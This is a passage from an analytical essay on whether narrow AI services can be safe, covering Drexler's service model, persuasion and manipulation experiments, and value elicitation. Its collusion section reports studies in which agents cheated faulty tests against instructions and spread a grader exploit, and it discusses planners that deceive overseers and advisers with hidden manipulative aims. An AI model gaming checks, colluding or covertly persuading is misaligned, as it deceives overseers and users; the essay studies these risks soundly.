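Even if people find good trees for safety tasks, services that are harmless individually might be dangerous in combination. Dai's pairing of a planner with an executor is an example, because a planner asked to cure cancer might propose deceiving anyone who would stop it.

Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it, "one level up", where people could find and correct them more easily. A client could also ask the planner to take a request in its ordinary sense rather than literally. His summary of Drexler's model includes the related argument that if services communicate only through defined channels, people can see what information each one receives and which other services it calls, even when they cannot see how it works inside.

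Dai imagined a builder who wanted an autonomous system quickly, and who would remove whatever made the plans suitable for human readers and train the planner to write for machines. Shah thought inspection might be easy enough to become normal practice, but he could not say exactly why problems one level up should be easier to deal with. He agreed with Dai that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

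Dividing a task makes it possible to inspect the intermediate steps, which is an advantage over a single system whose steps nobody can see. But someone still has to inspect them. A plan with thousands of steps can also be harmful as a whole even if each step is acceptable, a defect it shares with obfuscated arguments.

Drexler describes a more reassuring case, a system for engineering design. One service talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them, and a library stores useful results for later. Separate services develop better versions of all of these. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some state of the world, and a component that spent effort on anything other than its own task would score worse and be replaced. Involving the client also makes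 the system more useful, because its purpose is to make what the client wants.

This example is convincing partly because, as Drexler notes, human engineers already organise design in the same general way. He also warns that a system can give people what they think they want and still do great harm, and he compares this to news that spreads whether or not it is true.

Dai raised a further danger that good planning at the top would not remove. Many services may rely on the same low-level service, and a faulty or hostile one could subvert everything built on it. The ministry's sales forecaster, legal adviser and error tester might all use one search tool. If the tool leaves out unfavourable results, all three will agree, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

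### Collusion and copied cheating

The services meant to check one another might also collude to deceive people. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and becomes harder when there are many systems, when they differ in their histories and aims, and when a single defector can expose the deception. It is also harder when each system makes a one-off decision that most others cannot observe, and when the systems do not share knowledge of their situation.

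He points out that developers have ordinary reasons to create most of these conditions. Several different systems produce better proposals than one, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Developers can reuse fixed systems that keep no memory of earlier problems, and give each only the information its task requires. Under these conditions, adding untrusted systems can make the combined system more trustworthy.

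Meyerson and colleagues make a similar case for very small steps. A model that sees only the positions of some disks in a puzzle has little opportunity to coordinate with the models handling other steps. But many services now run on copies of a few general-purpose models, so they are less diverse than Drexler assumed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written after an incident with a swarm of OpenAI agents, suggests that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a given situation, other copies are likely to go wrong too. It recommends monitoring a group of agents with a system from a different model family, which is still unusual.

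Bad behaviour can also spread without collusion. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by breaking these instructions.

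When agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Much of the effect came from the appearance that cheating was allowed. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated.

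Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated, though it was nearly always labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%.

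These results count against the assumption that a service that behaves well alone will also do so in a group. They also support some of Drexler's precautions. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Using a variety of models would also help, since they differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

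Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. But something similar happened in a larger research exercise at Google DeepMind. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 open problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the other 34. The grader was a shared low-level service of the kind Dai worried about.

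A shared record also lets agents build on each other's findings, and isolating every service would remove that benefit. Isolation did no harm in the disk puzzle, because the position of the disks contained everything the next agent needed. The parts of the earpiece forecast depend on one another, so the services working on them would have to exchange much more information.

### Ngo's trade-off

Such dependence between parts underlies Ngo's trade-off between services weak enough to make safe and services powerful enough to compete with a unified agent. His example of a task that is hard to divide is his own essay, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, revise that impression often and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how several services could share the work of understanding an idea, or how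 one service that understood the idea would work with another that wrote the essay.

Ngo's argument allows for advanced AI with parts, but he claimed that parts whose roles people specify, or can even understand, will be outcompeted by parts that a system learns for itself. If a developer lets training decide what each part does, the parts may perform better, but they stop being services in Drexler's sense. Otherwise, Ngo remarked, each lobe of the human brain could be called a service. He thought the objection probably applied to iterated amplification too, though less strongly, because that method allows intermediate divisions of a task that people cannot follow.

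Developers might also abandon the division for efficiency. People use the same mental abilities for most of the things they do. If many services likewise needed similar abilities, it would take fewer resources to train those abilities once, in a single system, than separately for each service.

Ngo was particularly worried about the service that would combine all the others. It would need a broad understanding of the world to put modules together for an unfamiliar task, and it might have to work over very long periods to supervise a complex plan. If it had goals of its own, it could use every module to pursue them. He expected Drexler to answer that this overseer would consist of bounded services, in which case they would disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

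The forecasting results give some support to Ngo on this point. On the full set of 1,499 questions, Bosse and colleagues gave different models the same research, produced by GPT-5, and asked each for a final forecast. GPT-5 scored 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, where lower is better. Changing only the model that weighed the evidence therefore improved the score by 0.015, more than the 0.009 improvement from subquestions in the smaller sample. A developer who wanted better forecasts would have good reason to put the most capable general model at the top of the tree, where it would choose the questions and decide what the answers meant.

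## Does helping people judge persuasion take more general ability than persuading them?

People hearing an argument also have to decide what a set of findings means. Persuasion support would help them do this, and Dai's objection implies that such support is harder to build than a service that persuades them.

An AI trained to persuade is rewarded for each person whose mind it changes, and developers can measure this within a day on any subject, from rail fares to vaccines.

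Nobody has an equivalent training score for a tool that helps the audience judge arguments. If developers reward it whenever listeners keep their original opinion, it will learn to discredit every argument, including the sound ones. If they reward it for moving listeners towards the truth, someone has to supply the correct answer for each training example. In his exchange with Shah under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai wanted an AI that could "distinguish between good arguments and merely persuasive arguments", as one defence against the corruption of people's values. Arguments can be about anything, so making this distinction seems to require general reasoning.

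### How much ability persuasion takes

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

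Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computing power added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers then trained some models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference. Using a reward model, which scores another model's output, worked better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the persuasive effect of the openly available models by 2.3 points on average. Llama-3.1-8B,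 a small model, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Instructions mattered too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. The number of checkable claims a model made was the most useful predictor of how far it moved opinion.

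The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making the models more persuasive, since a large Llama model told to make up information became less accurate but no more persuasive. Scoring a system on changed minds does not reward it for checking its facts.

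The reward model in the Llama result was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, so a large general-purpose model chose every reply. The small model's 6-point effect without this help is better evidence that a small model can persuade people. That is roughly two-thirds of GPT-4o's effect, from a model with far weaker reasoning. The small model still had broad knowledge, which it needed to argue about hundreds of issues. Persuasion in these experiments was therefore a narrow task that required broad knowledge but only modest reasoning ability.

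### Experts, and the value of speed

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading general-purpose models with several groups of people. The table shows how many points each group shifted opinion, relative to a chat about a neutral subject, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
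|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had formerly raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more on average.

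The AI's lead seems to come from writing faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Matching a champion debater is still impressive, but nothing here suggests that the AI understood the issues more deeply than its human rivals.

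The coaching, a form of persuasion support for speakers, let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the listener's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

Listeners' sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of that partner's claims that were false. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

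### Persuaders need an audience

Participants in both sets of experiments were paid to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that argued only when the conversation offered a natural opening. They built a general assistant running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 people took part after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant used such openings to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Another group used an ordinary version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

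The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point in the covert campaign and 21 in the open conversation. The main obstacle for the covert campaign was a lack of chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant, basic income never came up for 40% of the users in the covert group. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a similarly slanted assistant, and it moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations.

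General ability helped the covert persuader only a little. It had to be a good enough assistant to keep people coming back and to recognise chances to persuade them, but neither produced much persuasion. A narrow persuader would find it even harder to get listeners.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive effects found in laboratories have so far not appeared outside them, and treats real-world persuasion as one of the "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to evaluate. This affects the training signal, because changed minds are easy to count among paid participants but much harder to count in an election. Persuaders therefore have a clear advantage in training only where an experiment resembles the setting in which they will work.

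### Correcting false beliefs

AI persuasion can also help people. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in *Science* in which people told a general-purpose model which conspiracy theory they believed and why, and the model answered with evidence against their reasons. Their belief fell, and the reduction lasted. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such dialogues, a larger effect than open conversation had in their own study.

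That change may be smaller than it looks. *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants in the original experiment rated an AI-written summary of their belief, which often included the evidence they had offered. Suppose someone believes that a company started a fire for the insurance money, and cites as evidence that the alarms were off. If the model shows that the alarms were on, the person may give the whole summary a lower rating and still believe that the company started the fire.

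A larger limitation is that these dialogues do not test whether an AI can judge an unfamiliar argument. For well-known conspiracy theories, investigators and journalists have already collected the evidence and worked out what it shows, so the model only has to find the relevant part and present it well. Other experiments have used AI conversations to make people adopt conspiracy beliefs, which takes the same skill, so the dialogue helps people only if someone has chosen the right conclusion for the model to argue.

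Checking individual claims is closer to what a listener needs. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments. On a sample of claims, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The task is narrow and easy to divide, although a general-purpose model did it.

A claim checker of this kind could run alongside a conversation and would catch many falsehoods. But 81% of the claims in those experiments were accurate, and a persuader can mislead people with true claims by leaving out those that support a different conclusion. Detecting the omission requires knowing what else matters to the question. The planner in the earpiece example faced the same difficulty when she had to think of the woman with the violent husband.

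### Warning people about manipulation

Some protection against AI persuasion requires no AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which some participants saw a short warning before they talked with a persuasive chatbot. The warning explained that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference.

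Warning people about a chatbot's motives may work better than telling them who wrote a message. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which authorship labels did not change how persuasive the messages were, even though most participants believed the labels.

A fixed warning paragraph is about as narrow as a service can be, and it removed half of the chatbot's persuasive effect. However, people read the same warning whether the chatbot is misleading them or telling them something true that they need to hear. Orchinik and Rand chose political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they did not test whether the warning would also weaken accurate persuasion, such as that in the conspiracy dialogues.

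Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a helper that reacts to what the persuader writes. They asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with an AI adviser. In half the conversations the adviser had a hidden goal, for example to sell a fund with a high fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. Advisers with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one.

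The warden was an off-the-shelf general-purpose model, weaker than the adviser. In further simulations with language models in place of the users, manipulation succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with the strongest. Gemma 3 4B, about half the size of the small Llama model, was among the best wardens at stopping manipulation while leaving honest advice alone. Simulated users are a poor guide to how people behave, but the human results support the same conclusion. A helper evidently doesn't have to be as capable as the persuader it watches.

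The wardens' mistakes support Dai's view better, because they were failures to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. With a warden present, honest advisers were 8.6 percentage points less likely to bring people to the right decision. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated honest advice to seek the best expected return as possible manipulation.

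Whether the warden prevents more bad decisions than it causes depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that 100 conversations in every 1,000 are manipulative, and that all bad decisions are equally harmful. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent 35 bad decisions in the manipulative conversations and cause about 77 in the honest ones. It would prevent as many as it caused only if about one conversation in five were manipulative. The real balance may be better, because manipulated decisions can be especially harmful. Some of the caution was also reasonable. People whose warden made them wary of giving an honest program access to a folder usually offered it particular files instead.

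Accurate warnings had an even larger effect in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that marked the manipulative replies, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. The chatbot moved people's beliefs by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without these warnings and by 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

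But the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and the researchers passed that choice to the interface, so the interface did not have to detect the manipulation itself. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics and aims from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while a language model's labels matched theirs barely more often than chance. The warden's task was easier because it only had to suspect manipulation, not name the tactic.

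Fixed warnings and small models can do a good deal to help people *resist* persuasion, so these experiments give little support to the idea that this takes a highly general system. Helping people *judge* persuasion, so that they still accept good arguments, is harder. Neither narrow systems nor general-purpose models did it reliably in these trials, so the evidence doesn't show how much general ability would be enough.

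### Advice that nobody has to accept

Another way to protect people is to give an AI adviser no reason to persuade them in the first place. Drexler points out that developers can optimise advice for its results in either of two ways. Let P(a) be the probability that a client follows advice *a*, and V(a) the expected value of the outcome if she does. For simplicity, let the outcome be worth 0 if she ignores it. An adviser optimised for results overall maximises

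P(a) × V(a)

An adviser optimised for the overall results of its advice has a reason to manipulate the client, because doing so can raise P(a), the probability that the client follows advice a. An adviser optimised for results *given that the client follows the advice* maximises only V(a), the value of those results, so it gains nothing by making acceptance more likely.

Take a patient with back pain, and suppose that the adviser can say one of three things:

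| Advice | P(a) | V(a) | P(a) × V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these exercises, described honestly | 0.3 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Do these exercises, with exaggerated warnings about what happens otherwise | 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 |
| Take these painkillers, described as a cure | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |

An adviser optimised for results overall would exaggerate when recommending the exercises. If it could not exaggerate, it would recommend the painkillers rather than describe the exercises honestly. An adviser that maximised V(a) would recommend the exercises, but it would score the same whether or not it exaggerated, since the first two rows tie. Developers would need to give it another reason to be honest, such as a penalty for false statements.

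Drexler would also have the adviser set out the costs, benefits and risks of each option, because people often want things they cannot reduce to a single score.

To measure V(a), developers need to estimate what following the advice would do for each patient, for example from a trial that assigns treatments at random. The average outcome among patients who follow the advice also depends on who those patients are. Suppose the exercises are worth 14 to fit patients and 6 to frail ones, and there are equal numbers of each. If the adviser's wording puts off the frail patients, the average rises from 10 to 14, although the exercises have not improved. Training the adviser on that average would reward it for influencing which patients follow its advice.

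Such trials are possible for back pain, but the ministry deciding about the earpiece has no comparable way to learn V(a), which is what it needs to know. Drexler's proposal removes a motive for distorting the estimate, but he acknowledges that the AI's competence still limits how good the estimate can be. A developer can measure P(a) in an afternoon by seeing who accepts the advice, whereas V(a) may take years to observe, and predicting it for an unprecedented decision may require the general reasoning that Dai had in mind.

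Drexler also concedes that competition may favour the wrong objective. If developers succeed by attracting demand, they have a reason to maximise P(a) alone, which in the example would favour the painkillers. He expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit and power, and thinks that effective countermeasures will probably also need AI that can influence large audiences. A health service that used AI to counter misleading medical advice would therefore need that AI to be persuasive, and its developers would have to resist scoring it by how many people it convinced.

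## Can a narrow system help people work out what they value?

An adviser that maximises V(a), as Drexler recommends, needs information about what the client values. We can safely assume that a client with back pain wants less pain. A woman choosing a care home for her father has less obvious aims, and an AI system could help her work them out in several ways.

A narrow system could infer from her searches that she wants somewhere within half an hour's drive, which is a preference within a task. It could interview her and summarise values she already holds, such as wanting her father to be able to refuse a bath or a visitor. It could also help her decide whether she ought to look after him at home, and whether her guilt is a good reason to do so, which might lead her to better values than she started with. All three are value clarification, but Dai's objection is mainly about the third kind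 of help.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes of what people mean by an AI system that learns what they want. A narrow value learner learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not replace their short-term goals with very different ones that might serve them better in the end. An ambitious value learner learns the person's preferences about the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation that people would want.

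"Narrow" here describes which values the system learns. It may still need broad knowledge, since even scheduling requires knowing that a call at six in the morning is inconvenient.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is so hard that nobody knows how to do it even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against that of others. An ambitious learner would have to extend those answers to questions such as which kinds of creature matter. In many such cases, he doubts there is any single thing a person wants.

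He argues that narrow value learning could still achieve a great deal, for three reasons. First, people have some short-term aims that protect their long-term interests, such as staying in control of their AI systems and learning more about what they want. An AI could pursue those aims with all its ability and leave the larger questions to its users. Second, it could correct errors in someone's reasoning without knowing what she should conclude. If the daughter counts the same cost twice when she compares two homes, the AI can point this out without having a view on what she owes her father. Third, people with good assistants might make very sophisticated plans of their own.

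This answers Dai well when the errors are easy to recognise. Everyone would agree that double counting is an error, but people on opposite sides of a moral argument regularly accuse each other of errors, and an AI that corrected one of them would be taking sides. The proposal also needs a reliable concept of "meaningful control". Christiano expects AI systems to keep that concept up to date by asking their users as circumstances change, which works only if the users' answers remain trustworthy.

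### Predicting what people would approve of

Drexler suggests training a model on the reactions people have recorded in news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns and moral philosophy, so that it can predict whether people would approve of an action or event. Developers could also invite the public to invent cases that fool the model, and then train it on those cases.

The model would judge events described to it but not forecast them. Suppose a planning service proposes to reduce a city's traffic by closing its hospitals. An approval model would reject the plan, because people object to closing hospitals. If the service proposed a wider road and nobody foresaw that it would attract more traffic, the model would have no reason to reject the plan.

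Such a model has a narrow task and broad knowledge, and it needs little reasoning when people have often reacted to similar cases. Drexler thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but "intractable" for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Dai worries about these broader tasks, so the two seem to agree on this point.

As a partial remedy, Drexler also suggests that a model refer a question to a person when it predicts that people will care strongly about something but cannot reliably predict whether they will approve of it. A model may predict concern more reliably than approval. A narrow service could plausibly do this well, because it only has to detect that a question is serious.

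### The creatures in the game

Dai gives an example of a question that past reactions might not settle. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she switch the game off? Does it help if she saves the game first, even if she never intends to run it again? What if she could recreate the same creatures from the number that seeded the game's random events, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game?

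The records that Drexler would use contain many reactions to killing and to switching off games. But whenever an animal or person has died, its experience has stopped for good, nobody could bring it back, and no exact copy of it was left alive. Because these three things have always happened together, the records cannot show which of them makes killing wrong, as the table illustrates.

| Why killing is wrong | An ordinary killing | Only copy of the game saved, but never run again | Game deleted while an identical copy runs elsewhere |
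|---|---|---|---|
| This creature's own experience stops for good | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nobody can bring the creature back | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |
| No exact copy of the creature is still living | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |

All three explanations fit ordinary killings equally well, so neither more records of ordinary killings nor a larger model would help choose between them. Science fiction writers and philosophers have discussed copied minds, but they mostly disagree. A model trained on their writing might predict how many people would choose each answer today, which is different from what those people would think after careful consideration.

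Drexler's test for concern would be more useful here. A model of human reactions would probably predict that people care about creatures that seem sentient, and it could prompt the player to wait. But Dai points out that keeping the game running is not necessarily safe, because if the creatures do not matter, it wastes resources that could do good elsewhere. The waste would be trivial for one game but considerable for billions, so at some point somebody has to work out whether the creatures matter.

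One commenter trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because grand theories have led people to commit mass murder even though their instincts told them it was wrong. Dai replied that instincts developed in a narrow range of situations and are unreliable outside it. He suggested using instinct and explicit reasoning to check each other. In the game, though, both may be uncertain.

### Interviewing people about their values

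Developers can also ask people new questions directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested a procedure called moral graph elicitation on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do.

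GPT-4, a general-purpose model, interviewed participants about what a chatbot should consider when it replies. If a participant began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what had guided a choice they had made themselves, or asked about a person they admired. It then wrote an editable "values card" listing what the participant paid attention to. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including some who had begun with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

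GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a person stopped acting on one card's value and began acting on another's. Participants judged whether the person had become wiser. If most thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose one participant thinks that value B is wiser than value A, and another thinks that value C is wiser than B. The first judgement raises B's rank, which gives the second judgement more weight. C therefore benefits from both judgements, although nobody compared it with A.

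About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. There was some evidence that the graph could bring out relevant experience. Among 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose to the top of the ranking as more participants contributed, but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This is encouraging, though only about 13 of the 60 conversations produced that value.

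The researchers also tested whether values carried over between questions. Participants endorsed cards written for other questions 38.3% of the time and cards for their own question 38.2% of the time. But the software had selected cards that resembled each participant's own value, which would have made the two rates more similar. The three questions were also familiar. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a moral graph is limited by existing human wisdom and may do poorly in situations very different from any that people have faced. The creatures in the game would present such a situation.

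They also acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories, so its biases could have affected every stage. Researchers could check this by having the model write equally good stories about people moving in the opposite direction. If participants also called those people wiser, the arrows would mainly reflect how well GPT-4 writes.

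The project was supported by OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the programme in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and identified assumptions that the teams shared but rarely stated. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

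### Writing statements for a group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine summarises the views of a group. In the experiments, up to five people each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second used each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election using the predicted rankings as ballots, and showed the group the leading statements. The participants voted and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write a revised set of statements.

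*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that the 5,734 participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts this preference at more than 56%, which is not overwhelming. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after simply sharing opinions.

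A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), attributes most of the system's success to the simulated election. The model that predicted people's rankings was Chinchilla, a relatively small and old language model, further trained on earlier participants' rankings. It predicted rankings better than a large, state-of-the-art model without that training. The comparison is at least two years old, so today's general-purpose models might predict rankings better than the trained Chinchilla did. The result is still good evidence that specialised training can matter more than general ability when a system only has to predict which summary people will endorse.

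The participants still did most of the thinking, since they wrote the opinions, criticised the drafts and voted. Tessler and colleagues note that the original design deliberately did not address whether the opinions were well informed. Five people who shared a mistake about the creatures in the game could all be satisfied with a statement that repeated it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus.

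Later proposals try to include many more people. With a thousand participants, the machine might produce bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether it had invented some of the opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. This is a form of the decomposition that Shah proposed, and it suits the task unusually well because people know in advance how to divide it. But if only one person at each table held a value, it could disappear in the first round, even though a hundred people shared it.

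Tessler and colleagues also suggest AI coaches that would ask people clarifying questions before they joined the group. They warn that a coach which builds rapport with people could also manipulate them.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time deliberation takes. Even with an efficient mediator, participants have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, so Habermolt delegates deliberation to AI representatives. This saves participants time, but they lose some of the occasions when they would hear an unfamiliar argument and change their minds. To represent someone properly, an AI would have to predict how that person's views would change, which is much closer to ambitious value learning than to summarising what the person has said.

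### When people's own answers go wrong

All these systems depend on people's reactions or answers, which Dai's human safety problems would make unreliable. Dai compares the accidental corruption of values to adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a machine learning system fail. For example, software may mislabel a photograph after a change too slight for people to see. An AI that searches for whatever a person will like most may in effect be searching for inputs that make her judgement fail. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but extremely appealing. A committee that considers ten plans will almost certainly not see one. An optimiser that scores ten million plans by predicted approval will find about ten on average, and will rank them at the top.

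Shah thought the comparison with adversarial examples was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and can often tell when a situation is unfamiliar. He said explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that enough discussion among well-meaning people might eventually reach the right answers. But he thought explicit reasoning could go wrong for long periods, and gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting its weaknesses.

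A more basic objection is that a person's values are the standard by which she judges things, so it is unclear how they could be mistaken. Dai answers that values probably make sense only within a limited range of situations. Outside it, a person's responses may be close to random, and it seems wrong to maximise random responses as if they were her real values. His argument is convincing for the creatures in the game, where someone might give different answers on Monday and Tuesday, but less so when she gives the same unusual answer every time and can explain why.

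In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad raise a related problem about firmly held values. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped some human values in a way that undermines them. For example, selection might have favoured people who cared more about their own group than about strangers, whether or not strangers matter less. An accurate summary of people's values would include this preference. To correct it, a system would need to know which values to discount, and Dale and Saad argue that many approaches to aligning AI will have to face this question.

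Deliberate corruption is also harder to resist for people who are unsure what matters, because they have to stay open to arguments, including manipulative ones. Someone who wants one simple thing can protect that aim and push others towards it. Someone who is unsure could protect herself by avoiding all outside contact, but Dai notes that this would badly damage her moral development.

### Philosophical difficulty

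Dai's broader case, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, is that a good long-term future seems to require correct answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. He lists five ways in which this might happen:

- People solve the important problems first and program the solutions into AI.
- People solve metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning. They can then build AI that solves the problems itself.
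- AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulations of people.
- Society halts technological progress for a long period, perhaps thousands or millions of years, while people work on the problems.
- AI systems are corrigible, meaning that their users can correct and redirect them. They keep their users safe while those who care about philosophy take the time they need.

Dai expects competition and poor coordination to make something go wrong on every route. He also grants a significant chance that people will be lucky and the problems will turn out easier than he fears, so the argument is about how much to rely on luck.

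Shah was most hopeful about corrigible AI. Shah argued that overseers who worry about their values changing could tell the AI, and it would take care not to change them. Dai replied that such an AI would need to ask its users many questions in a fast-changing world, and that the questions could corrupt the users' values. For example, an assistant that asked the daughter every week whether she still objected to the care home's rules might gradually wear down her objections. Shah suggested that the AI could hold back risky questions until it had helped people develop a theory of how values become corrupted.

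Waiting would help with the questions people already know are dangerous. For the others, the AI would need some of the theory to decide which ones to hold back.

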